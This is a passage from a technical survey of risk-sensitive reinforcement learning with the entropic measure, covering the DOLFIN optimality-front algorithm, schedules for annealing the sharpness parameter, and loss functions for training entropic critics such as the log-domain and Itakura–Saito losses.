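The FindBreaks routine changes η by this amount (or by 8ΔU/W² when it starts from η = 0), recomputes the values and repeats. Near a breakpoint, ΔU and the step size both approach zero, so the routine uses a minimum step ε until the best action changes. It could therefore miss a policy that is optimal only on an interval narrower than ε. In one test with two actions, FindBreaks located the breakpoint to within 0.01 after 22 evaluations, compared with 800 for an even grid.

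The full algorithm, DOLFIN (Distributional Optimality Front Iteration), runs FindBreaks inside a backward pass through the problem, which works because the entropic measure is time-consistent. It starts after the last step with a single interval of η and moves back one step at a time. For each state and current interval, it computes the return distribution of every action, assuming that the agent acts optimally from then on. FindBreaks then splits the interval wherever the best action changes, and DOLFIN stores the return distribution of the best action on each piece. Breakpoints found for later steps remain breakpoints for earlier ones.

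At the end, the designer has a return distribution for every policy on the list. From these distributions, the designer can calculate any measure, including the probability of a loss, VaR, CVaR, or a combination of these with the mean, and can change the measure without another run.

The amount of computation depends on the number of breakpoints. The proven upper limit on this number is exponential in the number of states and time steps, but there were few breakpoints in the experiments. In random one-state problems, increasing the number of actions from 5 to 50 raised the average number of breakpoints only from 1.25 to 2.36.

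### The inventory experiment

Marthe and colleagues tested the front on a shop that can hold 10 units of one product and places orders over 10 periods. Demand is random, every order has a fixed cost, and unsold stock costs money to keep. DOLFIN found 20 different policies. The table gives the probability that the total return is at or below a given fraction of the best achievable mean:

| Policy | One quarter | One third | One half |
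|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the optimality front | 1.26 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.40 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.26 × 10⁻³ |
| Chosen by the lowest Chernoff bound | 2.33 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.18 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.28 × 10⁻³ |
| Risk-neutral | 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.24 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.73 × 10⁻³ |
| Best history-dependent | 6.29 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.22 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.85 × 10⁻⁴ |

With the threshold at one quarter of the mean, the best policy on the front fails about one-ninth as often as the risk-neutral one. Almost a factor of two of this improvement comes from evaluating the true probability instead of its Chernoff bound. A policy that also takes its earnings so far into account fails one-twentieth as often as the best policy on the front. After a bad start, it can change the shop's orders to stay above the threshold, whereas an entropic policy's orders don't depend on past earnings.

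The improvement is much smaller for less extreme measures. CVaR at the 5% level was 32.54 for the front, about 3.5% higher than the 31.45 for the risk-neutral policy. The policy chosen by EVaR reached 32.28. An owner who cares about the average of the worst 5% of outcomes would lose little here by maximizing the mean.

How much an agent loses by ignoring past rewards also depends on the problem. In a version of the cliff problem where 10% of moves are random, the agent gets a reward only when it reaches the goal or falls, so it has no earlier rewards to remember. The best policy on the front had a 3.7% probability of falling, which equals the optimum over all policies, compared with 4.5% for the risk-neutral policy.

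DOLFIN needs a complete model and enough memory for the return distributions, and Marthe and colleagues leave the case of unknown transition probabilities to future work. It also searches only among entropic policies. The best policy for the owner's measure, even the best among policies that ignore past rewards, may not be optimal for any η, in which case DOLFIN won't find it.

### Comparing the procedures

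| Procedure | The owner states | The designer also needs | Computation | Sharpness in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | The largest acceptable bet or loss | Rewards in units the owner understands | One formula, then one planning run | 0.048 for x = 20 |
| EVaR | A tail level α | A model of the environment | Tens to hundreds of planning runs | 0.053 for the risky policy at α = 0.05 |
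| Detection error | An acceptable error rate | A model and the size of the dataset behind it | Repeated planning and simulation | 0.015 with 100 returns |
| Optimality front | A measure, or a preference among results | A complete model of a small problem | One long backward pass | Any value on the chosen side of 0.024 |

The front is the best choice when the problem is small enough for it, because the owner judges actual consequences and nobody has to interpret η. For larger problems, the gamble question takes so little effort that there is little reason to skip it, at least as a check on another method's value. Only the detection criterion accounts for the amount of data, but it becomes practically risk-neutral as data accumulate, so it should supplement an attitude to known risks.

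The resulting parameter value must still fall within the range set by the noise in the data. In the running example, with 1,000 observed returns, a tail level of 2% already puts the parameter at its upper limit of 0.063. A stricter tail level would need more data or targeted tests.

### When CVaR or a hard constraint serves better

The entropic measure's main advantage over CVaR is computational, and EVaR shares it. According to the summary by Su and colleagues, optimal policies for the entropic measure depend only on the current state, plus the time if there is discounting, whereas those for VaR and CVaR depend on the history with or without discounting.

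The advantage disappears if there is only one decision to make, or if the problem is small enough to add past rewards to the state. CVaR is then preferable for an owner who means a tail level literally, because EVaR can be much stricter at the same α. CVaR is also preferable when losses have heavy tails. For a power law, EVaR is minus infinity at every level below 1, as the entropic value is at every sharpness, while CVaR stays finite as long as the mean is. CVaR also has an advantage when there is little data, because its adversary can raise an outcome's probability by a factor of at most 1/α. The inventory results suggest that remembering past rewards may also be worth the extra computation when rewards vary a lot and the probability of a loss matters most.

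A hard constraint is better when no reward should compensate for a harm, as most owners would want if the loss stands for an injured person. An entropic agent has only an implicit limit. At a sharpness of 0.046, it will refuse a 1% chance of losing 100 whatever the prize, but it will accept a 1% chance of losing 90, or a one-in-a-million chance of losing 290, if the prize is large enough.

Such a rule can limit the probability of harm or forbid certain actions. With a probability limit, the designer can find the policies on the optimality front that meet the limit and choose the one with the highest mean. Checking a limit of p from experience takes about 3/p episodes without an accident. Forbidding an action doesn't require probabilities, but it does require a reliable way to recognise the action before the agent takes it.

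## Changing the parameter during learning and from state to state

The procedures in the previous section give one value of η for a whole task. But an agent's estimates are noisiest when it starts learning, and they stay noisy in states that it rarely visits. Suppose the error in a single observation of an action's value has a standard deviation of 50. The average of n independent observations then has an error with standard deviation σ = 50/√n. For a tolerable bias of b = 1, the limit 2b/σ² on the sharpness is n/1250, which is 0.0008 after one visit, 0.08 after 100 and 0.8 after 1,000. A state with ten visits has a limit of 0.008, even if the agent has visited other states many more times.

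### Lasting and temporary parameters

Whether η should change depends on its purpose. If η is negative because the agent's owner dislikes known risks, it should stay, since the agent would need it even if it knew every value and probability exactly. A soft maximum that only protects the agent from its own noisy estimates should become the ordinary maximum once those estimates are accurate. Changing a parameter gradually on a schedule is called annealing.

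*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) uses a biased coin to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is about the coin's bias and shrinks with every flip, while aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of the next flip, which never shrinks. An agent can treat the two differently because each node of a decision tree can have its own parameter. The η over actions can rise towards infinity while a negative η over random outcomes stays fixed.

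Most of the rules for changing η date from 2015 to 2019, and nearly all of them concern the soft maximum over actions.

### G-learning

Q-learning overestimates values early on, because the maximum of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, replaced the maximum with log-mean-exp and let η grow. They work with costs. Written for rewards, the update is

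G(s,a) ← (1 − λ) G(s,a) + λ [r + γ M_η(G(s′,·))], with η = kt

where λ is the step size, t counts the updates and k is a constant. The reference distribution is a prior policy, usually uniform. For a fixed η, the values converge with probability one if the agent keeps visiting every state and action and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

The argument for changing η assumes that the action-value estimates are correct on average. The update's target is too low at η = 0, where it is the average over all actions, and too high at η = ∞, where it is the maximum of noisy estimates. It rises continuously with η, so some value in between makes the target correct on average.

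This proves that the right η exists but gives no way to find it, and some arithmetic suggests that no single schedule could follow it. For two actions worth 10 and 0, with uniform weights and independent Gaussian errors, the soft maximum is correct on average at η = 0.29 if the errors have a standard deviation of 10, at 2.7 if it is 5, and at about 280 if it is 2.5. Halving the errors takes four times as much data, so here the ideal η grows much faster than linearly with the amount of data. But if both actions are worth 10, the plain mean is already correct, and the ideal η is 0 at every noise level. Fox and colleagues note that the schedule could depend on the state, but they used the linear one. They also tried making η inversely proportional to the recent size of the agent's prediction errors, with similar results.

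Their main tests used an 8 × 8 grid in which moves sometimes slip sideways. They ran each algorithm 100 times for 250,000 updates. When the costs were noisy, G-learning had less bias, smaller errors and a better policy than all five alternatives, including Q-learning and double Q-learning. Keeping η at 0 throughout also beat Q-learning at first, before falling behind. But G-learning had the benefit of tuning, since five preliminary runs chose k for each problem:

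| Problem | k | η after 250,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, cost of 1 per step | 10⁻³ | 250 |
| Grid, costs with standard deviation 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 25 |
| Random grids, costs with standard deviation 4 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5 |
| Cliff | 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 |

The best schedule was slower when the costs were noisier, as the theory predicts.

In the cliff problem, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step and 5 for walking off the edge, which also sends it back to the start. It moves at random 10% of the time. Q-learning learns the shortest route, along the edge, and keeps falling off because of the random moves. Expected SARSA, which averages over the agent's actual policy, learns to keep away from the edge. G-learning keeps away even more reliably, although its update contains no information about the random moves.

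The last column of the table shows why the agent is cautious. At η = 0.25 the temperature is 4, close to the penalty for a fall, so the soft maximum near the edge still gives noticeable weight to stepping off. If η kept rising, G-learning's values would approach those of Q-learning, and the agent would return to the edge, where it would risk falling for as long as it kept making random exploratory moves.

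### A Boltzmann average with a rising parameter

The Boltzmann average with a fixed η can have several fixed points because it isn't a non-expansion. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates*, proved that repeated backups nevertheless converge to the optimal values if η_t goes to infinity. Their proof compares each backup with an ordinary one. The Boltzmann average of n values is at most (log n)/η below the maximum, and discounting shrinks every earlier error by a factor of γ per backup. After t backups the error is therefore at most

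γᵗ × (initial error) + log n × Σ_k γᵗ⁻ᵏ/η_k

where k runs from 1 to t. If η_k grows without limit, both terms go to zero.

How fast η_t grows also matters. With four actions and γ = 0.9, the second term after 100 backups is about 0.15 for η_t = t and 0.002 for η_t = t². The tests used a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 in the far corner. If the agent moves only along rows and columns, that reward is at least 18 moves away and worth at most 0.17 at the start, so an error of 0.15 would be serious. The linear schedule did leave a noticeable error in the tests.

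When the transition probabilities are known, raising η faster is better, and η_t = t¹⁰ was about as fast as the ordinary maximum. When the agent has to learn from experience, raising η quickly commits it to early, inaccurate estimates. In the grid, learning with η_t = t² worked best, η_t = t did worse than Q-learning, and powers above 2 gave results closer to those of Q-learning.

For deep Q-networks, Pan and colleagues used η_t = ct² and adjusted c during training, using the gradient of the error on the next piece of experience. Over 49 Atari games, with three runs each, the new agent's median score was 104.5% of a human's, compared with 84.7% for a standard DQN, and it scored higher than the DQN in 40 games. With a constant c tuned for each game, the median was 104.0% and the agent scored higher than the DQN in 33 games. Song and colleagues had already found that a Boltzmann average with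 a fixed η improves on the maximum. The summary results don't include such an average, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain comes from the schedule.

### A policy parameter for each state

Mellowmax returns a value, not a way of choosing actions. Asadi and Littman looked for action probabilities whose average value equals mellowmax, and among these chose the ones with the highest entropy. The result is a Boltzmann policy with its own parameter β in every state, found by solving

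Σ_a exp(β[Q(s,a) − M_η]) [Q(s,a) − M_η] = 0

The derivative of the left side with respect to β is a sum of squares with positive weights, so the left side increases with β and the equation has only one solution, which a standard root-finding routine can compute. SARSA with this policy converges to a single solution because its average target is mellowmax, which is a non-expansion.

For the values 0, 6 and 9 at η = 1, mellowmax is 7.95 and β is only 0.34, so the agent picks the best action 71% of the time. A Boltzmann policy at η = 1 would pick it 95% of the time. The difference is larger for clearly inferior actions. With two actions and η = 1, the agent takes the worse one 6.9% of the time if it is 10 points worse and 0.6% of the time if it is 110 points worse. A Boltzmann policy with the same η would take an action that is 10 points worse only 0.005% of the time. Exploration lowers the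 agent's expected action value by up to (log n)/η in each state, even where one action is disastrous.

The rule solves the convergence problem, but the parameter β depends on how far apart the estimates are, not on how reliable they are. A state visited ten times and one visited 10,000 times get the same β if their estimates are the same. η also stays fixed, so the agent never stops exploring.

### A target for the policy's randomness

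Soft actor-critic is a widely used algorithm for continuous actions, such as motor torques. One neural network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates their values. The algorithm adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a temperature τ = 1/η, to the reward. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) replaced the fixed temperature with a constraint. The agent maximises its return while keeping the average entropy of its policy at or above a target H̄. The temperature becomes the price of this constraint, and gradient steps adjust it:

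τ ← τ − λ [H(π) − H̄]

The temperature rises when the policy is less random than the target and falls when it is more random. Because the constraint applies to the average over states, the policy can be nearly deterministic in states where one action is clearly best and more random in states where several are about equally good.

This kind of update provably converges under convexity assumptions, which neural networks violate. The paper acknowledges this but reports that the method works in practice. In its benchmarks, soft actor-critic performed consistently across tasks and outperformed the alternatives on the hardest ones.

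The rule also makes the policy independent of the unit of reward. If every reward becomes ten times larger, the temperature rises tenfold and the policy stays the same. The designer has to choose a target entropy instead of a temperature, commonly minus the number of action dimensions. For example, *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023) used −18 for an underwater vehicle with 18 control parameters. If those actions are independent Gaussians with equal entropy, each has a standard deviation of about 0.09.

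A constant target for the policy's randomness keeps a fully trained agent as random as a new one. One way to make the policy less random over time is to lower the target during training, as *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) does.

### K-learning

K-learning, which O'Donoghue introduced in 2018, derives the temperature from the agent's uncertainty. The agent has beliefs about each action's value X_i, which it updates as it gathers data. For any positive temperature τ,

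E[max_i X_i] ≤ τ log Σ_i E[exp(X_i/τ)]

where the expectations are over those beliefs. This holds because the largest of several positive numbers is never more than their sum. The agent can choose the τ that makes the right side smallest, which gives the tightest bound.

If the beliefs are Gaussian with means μ_i and standard deviations σ_i, each action gets an optimistic value

K_i = μ_i + σ_i²/(2τ)

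and the agent chooses actions with Boltzmann probabilities at the same temperature. The bonus σ²/(2τ) is the same size as the bias that noise causes in a soft maximum, ησ²/2. In G-learning this bias is an error to avoid, while K-learning adds it on purpose so that the agent tries actions it knows little about. For n actions with equal means and equal σ, the best choice is τ = σ/√(2 log n). The corresponding η is √(2 log n)/σ, the sharpness at which a single extreme error starts to dominate. As the agent learns and σ shrinks, the temperature falls without a schedule.

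For example, suppose one action is known to be worth 10 and another has an expected value of 8:

| σ of the uncertain action | Best temperature | K-learning tries it | Probability that it is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 62% of the time | 34% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 13% of the time | 2.3% |

Thompson sampling, a popular alternative, draws one set of values from the agent's beliefs and takes the action that is best under those values, so it would try the uncertain action with the probabilities in the last column. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (2020) applies K-learning to repeated games and describes K-learning as an approximation to Thompson sampling with deterministic optimism. In this example, that optimism makes K-learning explore considerably more than Thompson sampling.

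The main theoretical result is a bound on regret. For episodes of L steps, S states, A actions and T steps in total, the expected regret is at most of order

L^{3/2} √(SAT)

apart from logarithmic factors, so the average loss per step shrinks like 1/√T. This is within a factor of L of the known lower bound, although O'Donoghue warns that the two aren't strictly comparable because they rest on different assumptions. The bound is an average over problems drawn from a known prior, not a guarantee for every problem. It also assumes that no state recurs within an episode. A designer can ensure this by making a separate copy of each state for each time step, which increases the bound by a factor of √L. The paper's numerical example found K-learning competitive with other leading methods.

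(The paper also states that the agent becomes risk-neutral as τ goes to zero. By its own formula, this happens as τ goes to infinity.)

A K-learning agent is risk-seeking about what it doesn't know, so more data corrects its optimism. The error in control as inference is different because the agent is optimistic about chance outcomes, such as the toss of a fair coin, and more data can't correct that.

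### Annealing since 2025

Recent work anneals the parameter for other reasons, and sometimes in the opposite direction. In most actor-critic methods, the critic estimates the value of the current policy, so its estimates improve only after the policy does. Using a maximum in the critic's target speeds up learning but overestimates noisy values. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (Omura, Ota and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts near the maximum and moves towards the mean under the current policy.

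With continuous actions, the maximum is hard to compute, so they use an expectile. The critic minimises a squared error in which targets above its estimate have weight κ and targets below it have weight 1 − κ. A κ near 1 gives a result near the maximum, and κ = 0.5 gives the mean. The schedule is

κ(t) = κ₀ − (κ₀ − 0.5) t/T

where T is the length of training. After 3 million steps on ten simulated locomotion tasks, adding this schedule to soft actor-critic raised the average score from 657.9 to 746.1. For TD3, another actor-critic method, the score rose from 492.7 to 740.3. The confidence intervals don't overlap in either case, and the schedule also did better than a constant κ.

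This seems to contradict G-learning, which starts at the mean and ends at the maximum. The difference arises partly because the two methods average over different policies. G-learning's mean weights all actions equally, while an actor-critic's mean follows a policy that keeps improving, so it ends up close to the maximum. Exploration may explain the rest. Omura and colleagues argue that early overestimation helps because the agent tries overrated actions and corrects its estimates. Fox and colleagues described the same process for agents that mostly follow their own estimates. In the grid tests of G-learning, however, a random procedure picked every state and action, so overestimating an action couldn't lead the agent to try it. Early optimism is therefore more useful when the agent chooses its own actions than when the data come from elsewhere.

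In random environments, an expectile with a high κ gives more weight to lucky transitions as well as to good actions, because the critic learns from one sampled transition at a time. Lowering κ to 0.5 removes this optimism by the end of training, but the optimism could mislead the agent before then.

van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness*, use annealing to make learning from a fixed dataset converge. Fitted Q-iteration computes backup targets from the data, fits a function to them by regression, and repeats. The exact log-mean-exp backup always brings two guesses closer together, but the regression can push them apart again. They show that this doesn't happen close to the solution if the regression weights states and actions by how often the resulting policy would visit them. The region in which this works shrinks as the temperature falls.

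Their algorithm therefore starts at a temperature so high that any starting point works, and cools geometrically:

τ_j = τ₀ (τ_target/τ₀)^{j/J}, for j = 0, 1, …, J

Cooling from 100 to 1 in ten equal-ratio stages, for example, multiplies the temperature by 0.63 each time. Each stage starts from the previous stage's result, so the estimate stays within the shrinking region. With exact calculations, the method converges from any starting point to the solution for any positive target temperature, provided that the fitted functions can represent that solution and the data cover the states and actions the policy would visit. To reach the ordinary maximum, the algorithm stops cooling at a positive temperature and switches to the maximum directly. This requires a further condition on how often the best two actions are nearly tied.

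This schedule is a way to compute a solution. Annealing can therefore also help when the designer wants to keep a particular temperature permanently, as long as the schedule ends at that temperature.

### Annealing a soft minimum

Reversing the sign of every reward turns a soft minimum over actions into a soft maximum. The convergence results for G-learning, the rising Boltzmann parameter and annealed fitted Q-iteration therefore also apply to soft minima, as long as the backup takes an ordinary mean over next states. But all the experiments described above used soft maxima, and the reasons for annealing don't extend to soft minima as easily as the proofs do.

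The main problem with sharpening the soft minimum as the agent gains experience is that the agent is least cautious at the start, when it knows least. Suppose the agent in the running example knows that the risky policy has a 1% chance of −100, but raises its sharpness along the noise limit n/1250 given at the start of this section. It starts to prefer the sure 5 only when its sharpness reaches 0.024, on its 30th visit. By then it has tried the risky policy 29 times, with a 25% chance of at least one catastrophe. This may be acceptable in a simulator if the sharpness stops rising at the owner's chosen value. In the real world, it is safer to use that value from the beginning and reduce the noise by other means.

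Soft actor-critic's rule carries over better. The reversed rule keeps the imaginary opponent's divergence from the reference distribution at a fixed budget c:

τ ← τ + λ [KL(w‖p) − c]

where w is the tilted distribution. For a single decision with c = log(1/α), the temperature settles where EVaR at level α would put it. The budget represents a lasting attitude to risk, and it doesn't depend on the unit of reward.

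Reversing K-learning gives a pessimistic agent that subtracts σ²/(2τ) from each uncertain value. With 100 equally good actions, reducing σ from 5 to 0.5 raises the sharpness from 0.61 to 6.1 but lowers the penalty on each action from 7.6 to 0.76. The agent becomes less cautious as the sharpness rises because the formula applies to its beliefs, which are becoming more precise. The regret bound no longer holds after the reversal, because a pessimistic agent may never try an action it knows little about. Suppose one action is worth exactly 5 and another has an expected value of 8 with σ = 5. At a sharpness of 0.5, the agent values the second at only 1.75, so it never tries that action and σ never shrinks. Such pessimism suits an agent that learns from a fixed dataset much better than one that has to explore.

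A designer can also keep η fixed and still make the agent less cautious as evidence accumulates, by applying the entropic measure to the agent's beliefs and the random outcomes together. Suppose the agent doesn't know the probability of the catastrophe and initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After N runs without a catastrophe, it assigns a probability of 1/(N + 2) to one on the next run. A risk-neutral agent prefers the risky policy to the sure 5 after 21 safe runs, but an agent with a sharpness of 0.048 needs about 720. Those runs have to come from a simulator or supervised tests, because the agent won't choose the risky policy until it has seen them.

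## Training neural networks on the entropic objective and checking the result

The convergence proofs for entropic Q-learning assume a table with an entry for every state and action. Most applications have too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates the values instead and learns by gradient descent on stored transitions. Several natural ways to write its loss function either remove the sensitivity to risk or make learning unstable. The missing sensitivity is easy to overlook because the agent can still collect a good average return.

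### One next state inside the logarithm

A risk-neutral critic moves Q(s,a) towards r + γV(s′) for each stored transition. The entropic backup replaces V(s′) with a log-mean-exp over all possible next states, but a stored transition contains only one of them. With only one sample, the logarithm cancels the exponential, as it does in tabular Q-learning, and minimising squared error gives the plain mean. In the running example (−100 with probability 0.01, otherwise 10), the network learns 8.9 at every sharpness, although the soft minimum at η = −0.1 is −54.

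Using more samples per target helps only slowly. The average target is 1.7 if a simulator supplies ten next states per target, and a hundred lower it only to the −33 calculated earlier. Noorani and colleagues point out that an expectation inside a logarithm typically violates the assumptions behind temporal-difference learning, in which an agent corrects its estimates using sampled targets.

### Learning the exponentiated value

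The standard repair, as in the second table-based algorithm of Thoppe and colleagues, is to learn Z(s,a) = exp(ηQ(s,a)), for which one transition gives an unbiased target. Without discounting, Z satisfies

Z(s,a) = E[exp(ηr) Z(s′,a′)]

Noorani and colleagues use this equation in an algorithm called R-AC (risk-sensitive actor-critic), whose critic minimises the squared difference between the two sides.

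The difficulty is that Z can be extremely large or small. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, each step with the pole upright earns a reward of 1, so with a discount of 0.99 a good policy has a discounted return of nearly 100. At η = 1, Z is then about 10⁴³, but the single-precision format that most networks use only goes up to about 10³⁸. At η = −1, Z is about 10⁻⁴⁴, which is practically zero.

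The loss is also badly balanced between states. A small error in Q contributes to it in proportion to exp(2ηQ). At η = −0.1, an error of one point in a state worth −100 counts 3.6 billion times as much as the same error in a state worth 10, so the network hardly learns the values of good states.

In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) trained such a network on Cart-Pole with η at −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. Values and gradients were almost zero for negative η and orders of magnitude too large for positive η, and only one of the four settings led to an optimal policy. Learning can fail the same way with a table instead of a network. In their 10 × 10 grid with a cliff, η = −10 made the values so extreme that the agent couldn't reach its destination.

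With discounting, these methods replace Z(s′,a′) with its γ-th power, which gives the step-by-step objective with sharpness γ|η|. Noorani and colleagues present this as an approximation to the entropic measure of the whole discounted return, exact when γ is 1, but the two can differ greatly even when γ is close to 1. For example, if each reward has independent Gaussian noise and the task never ends, the penalty for risk is 1 + γ times as large under the step-by-step objective as under the whole-return objective, or almost double at γ = 0.99.

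### Preventing overflow

When all the terms of a log-mean-exp are available, a program can avoid overflow with the shift from the first section, which subtracts the largest value, or the smallest if η is negative. For example, if the values are −1000 and −900 with equal probabilities and η = −1, direct computation requires exp(1000), which overflows even in double precision. After subtracting −1000, the exponents are 0 and −100, and the result is −999.3.

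Subtracting the wrong value gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but can still overflow on a computer. After subtracting −900, the exponents are 100 and 0, and exp(100) is too large for single precision. *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Enders, Harrison and Schiffer, 2024) subtracts the largest value, although its experiments use negative η. This does not cause overflow as long as the action values differ by less than about 88 times the temperature.

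The shift doesn't help a network that outputs Z directly, because the output itself is too large or too small. It also doesn't correct the error from using a single sample.

### A critic in the log domain

Granados and Pacheco keep the loss for Z but have the network output its logarithm. Their critic works as follows:

1. The network outputs U(s,a), an estimate of ηQ(s,a), so exp(U) takes the place of Z.
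2. The target for U is y = ηr + γU(s′,a′), where a′ is the actor's next action with a little noise added.
3. The gradient of the squared error between exp(U) and exp(y) is proportional to exp(U)(exp(U) − exp(y)). The algorithm rewrites this as exp(m) × f, where m = U + max(U, y) and f always lies between −1 and 1.
4. It subtracts a constant from every m in the batch, the smallest m for negative η and the largest for positive η.
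5. It clips the result to the range from −5 to 5 and only then takes the exponential.

The rest of the method is based on TD3, which trains two critics and uses the lower of their values in the target. When η is negative, the lower value corresponds to the larger U. The paper's formula correctly uses the larger U in this case, but its pseudocode uses the minimum for both signs of η.

The actor follows the gradient of U/η, with no exponential factor. The exact policy gradient weights each state by how often the agent would visit it under exponentially tilted transition probabilities. The algorithm instead uses states from the replay buffer, its store of past transitions, without tilting them. Granados and Pacheco prove that such a step still improves a policy that has separate parameters for each state, but a neural network doesn't.

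### What the clip does to the objective

Step 4 on its own mostly changes the size of the updates. Step 5 changes the value that the critic learns. For negative η, it limits the weight of any transition to e⁵, or about 148, times the smallest weight in the batch. The result then depends on which other states are in the batch. For the running example at η = −0.1, averaging the clipped gradients over many batches gives these values (plain arithmetic, for a critic with a separate U for each state):

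| Other states in every batch | Learned value |
|---|---|
| None | −54 |
| A state with a certain value of 10 | 4.0 |
| A state with a certain value of 50 | 9.9 |

In the last row, the ordinary outcome and the catastrophe both reach the limit, so they get equal weight per transition and only the factor f distinguishes them. f can't go below −1, however bad the catastrophe is. The learned value is above even the mean of 8.9, so an agent trained to be cautious takes the gamble over a sure 5.

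Even when the batch contains no other states, the clip hides a catastrophe if exponential tilting would multiply the catastrophe's probability by more than 148. If the catastrophe has a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the true soft minimum is −31, but the clipped critic learns 8.4.

Ordinary transitions reach the clipping limit in states whose value is more than 2.5 temperatures (2.5/|η|) below that of the best state in the batch. In Granados and Pacheco's robot tasks, η was between −0.05 and −0.0025, so this threshold ranged from 50 to 1,000. They clip for numerical stability and don't analyse how this affects the objective, so the η they report may overstate how risk-averse their agents are.

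### Tests of the log-domain critic

On Cart-Pole, the new critic learned optimal policies at all four values of η. The task has no randomness, so this shows that the method is numerically stable but not that it handles risk correctly.

A second task was to balance an inverted pendulum, with noise of standard deviation 1 added to the reward whenever the cart was to the right of a certain point. In five runs at each setting, agents trained at η = 1 sought out the noisy region and agents trained at η = −1 avoided it, and both kept a high average return. R-AC learned poor policies that showed no clear preference for or against risk.

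The main tests used three simulated robots, Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, which could earn reward by moving in either direction. One direction led to a region where the reward had added noise with a standard deviation of 10 (7 for Ant). By the Gaussian formula, a standard deviation of 10 lowers the value of each step there by 0.5 at η = −0.01 and by 2.5 at η = −0.05. Across ten runs, the agents spent little time in the noisy region after a million steps. Their average returns were higher than R-AC's on every task and similar to those of a mean–variance method, except on Ant, where they were higher.

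The comparison is slightly unfair to R-AC because its η could be no closer to zero than −0.01, while the new method could also use −0.0025. More importantly, with Gaussian noise the entropic measure is just the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The reported measures were average return and the share of time spent in the noisy region, and an agent could do well on both while ignoring a rare catastrophe.

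### The Itakura–Saito loss

Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss*, avoid exponentials of the values themselves. Let x be the sampled target, r + V(s′), let V be the current estimate, and let z = η(x − V). The loss is

(exp(z) − z − 1) / η²

Setting the derivative of the expected loss with respect to V to zero gives E[exp(η(x − V))] = 1, and solving for V gives exactly M_η(x). Each update needs only one next state, because the logarithm appears only when we solve for the minimum. The loss comes from the Itakura–Saito distance, a measure used in audio processing, and Udovichenko and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Murray and colleagues with first using it for hedging.

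The loss depends only on the difference between target and estimate, so adding a constant to every value doesn't change it. The squared error of exponentials, by contrast, would shrink by a factor of e²⁰⁰ if every value rose by 1,000 at η = −0.1. For small errors the Itakura–Saito loss is close to half the squared error, and for negative η it penalises overestimates much more than underestimates. (One figure caption in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

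An older alternative, the softplus loss, also depends only on the difference. Its gradient is the error multiplied by a weight between 0 and 2, which keeps it from exploding, but it gives the correct value only if the targets have a Gaussian distribution. For the running example at η = −0.1, the four losses have these minima:

| Loss | Learned value |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 8.9 |
| Squared error of exponentials | −54 |
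| Softplus | 7.5 or −99.6, depending on the starting value |
| Itakura–Saito | −54 |

The softplus loss has two local minima here, neither near the true value. Udovichenko and colleagues suspect that its lack of convexity also made its results vary more between runs.

They compared the last three losses on trading problems with ten time steps, using five runs for each. When the returns were Gaussian, all three learned the known exact values about equally well. When the final reward was a quadratic function of the price, softplus learned the wrong values. The third problem was to hedge a call option, a contract whose payout rises with the stock price above a set level. At η = −10, every run with the squared error of exponentials failed, while the other two losses converged. As η approached zero, both came close to the known risk-neutral price, about 0.08, but the Itakura–Saito loss was more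 stable at high sharpness. (A sharpness of 10 is less extreme than it sounds, because the standard deviation of the total price change was only 0.2.)

The Itakura–Saito loss still has an exponential gradient. If an agent uses it to update a single table entry with η = −0.1 and a step size of 0.01, one catastrophe moves an estimate of 10 to about −5,980. Each later return raises the estimate by at most 0.1, so recovery takes about 59,000 returns. In the trading tests, Udovichenko and colleagues therefore clipped each component of the batch gradient at 1 and the length of the whole gradient at 10.

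How much this matters depends on the number of draws per state in each batch. If each batch contains only ten draws from the running example, clipping the batch gradient at 1 gives a learned value of 9.9. With 1,024 draws, which is their batch size, nearly every batch contains several catastrophes and the learned value is close to −54. But a batch of 1,024 transitions from a large problem may contain only one or two from any particular state.

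### Gumbel regression

*Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) derives the same function by assuming that the errors in the values follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random draws. Maximum likelihood then gives the loss exp(z) − z − 1, with z = η(x − V) as before. The derivation is for positive η, so the V that minimizes the loss is a soft maximum.

The method applies this loss to actions and not to next states. It fits V(s) to the values of actions that appear in the data, which gives a soft maximum with the data's own policy as the reference distribution. It then fits Q(s,a) to r + γV(s′) with ordinary squared error. As a result, the agent is optimistic about its choice of actions but not about random transitions. The method never evaluates actions missing from the data, which is useful when the agent can't collect more.

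Large errors are a problem here too. *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) replaces the exponential with the first terms of its power series. If we keep terms up to the second power of z, the loss is ordinary squared error and the result is the mean. If we keep terms up to the fourth power, the loss at η = −0.1 gives −12 for the running example. Truncating the series makes training easier, but the result responds less to rare extremes and η no longer has its usual meaning.

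### Risk-sensitive soft actor-critic

Enders and colleagues adapted soft actor-critic to the entropic measure for problems with a few discrete actions. They first had the critic learn Z, and for negative η the agent learned only to stand still. They then had it learn Q directly from the target

r + (1/η) log Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) exp(ηγQ(s′,a′))

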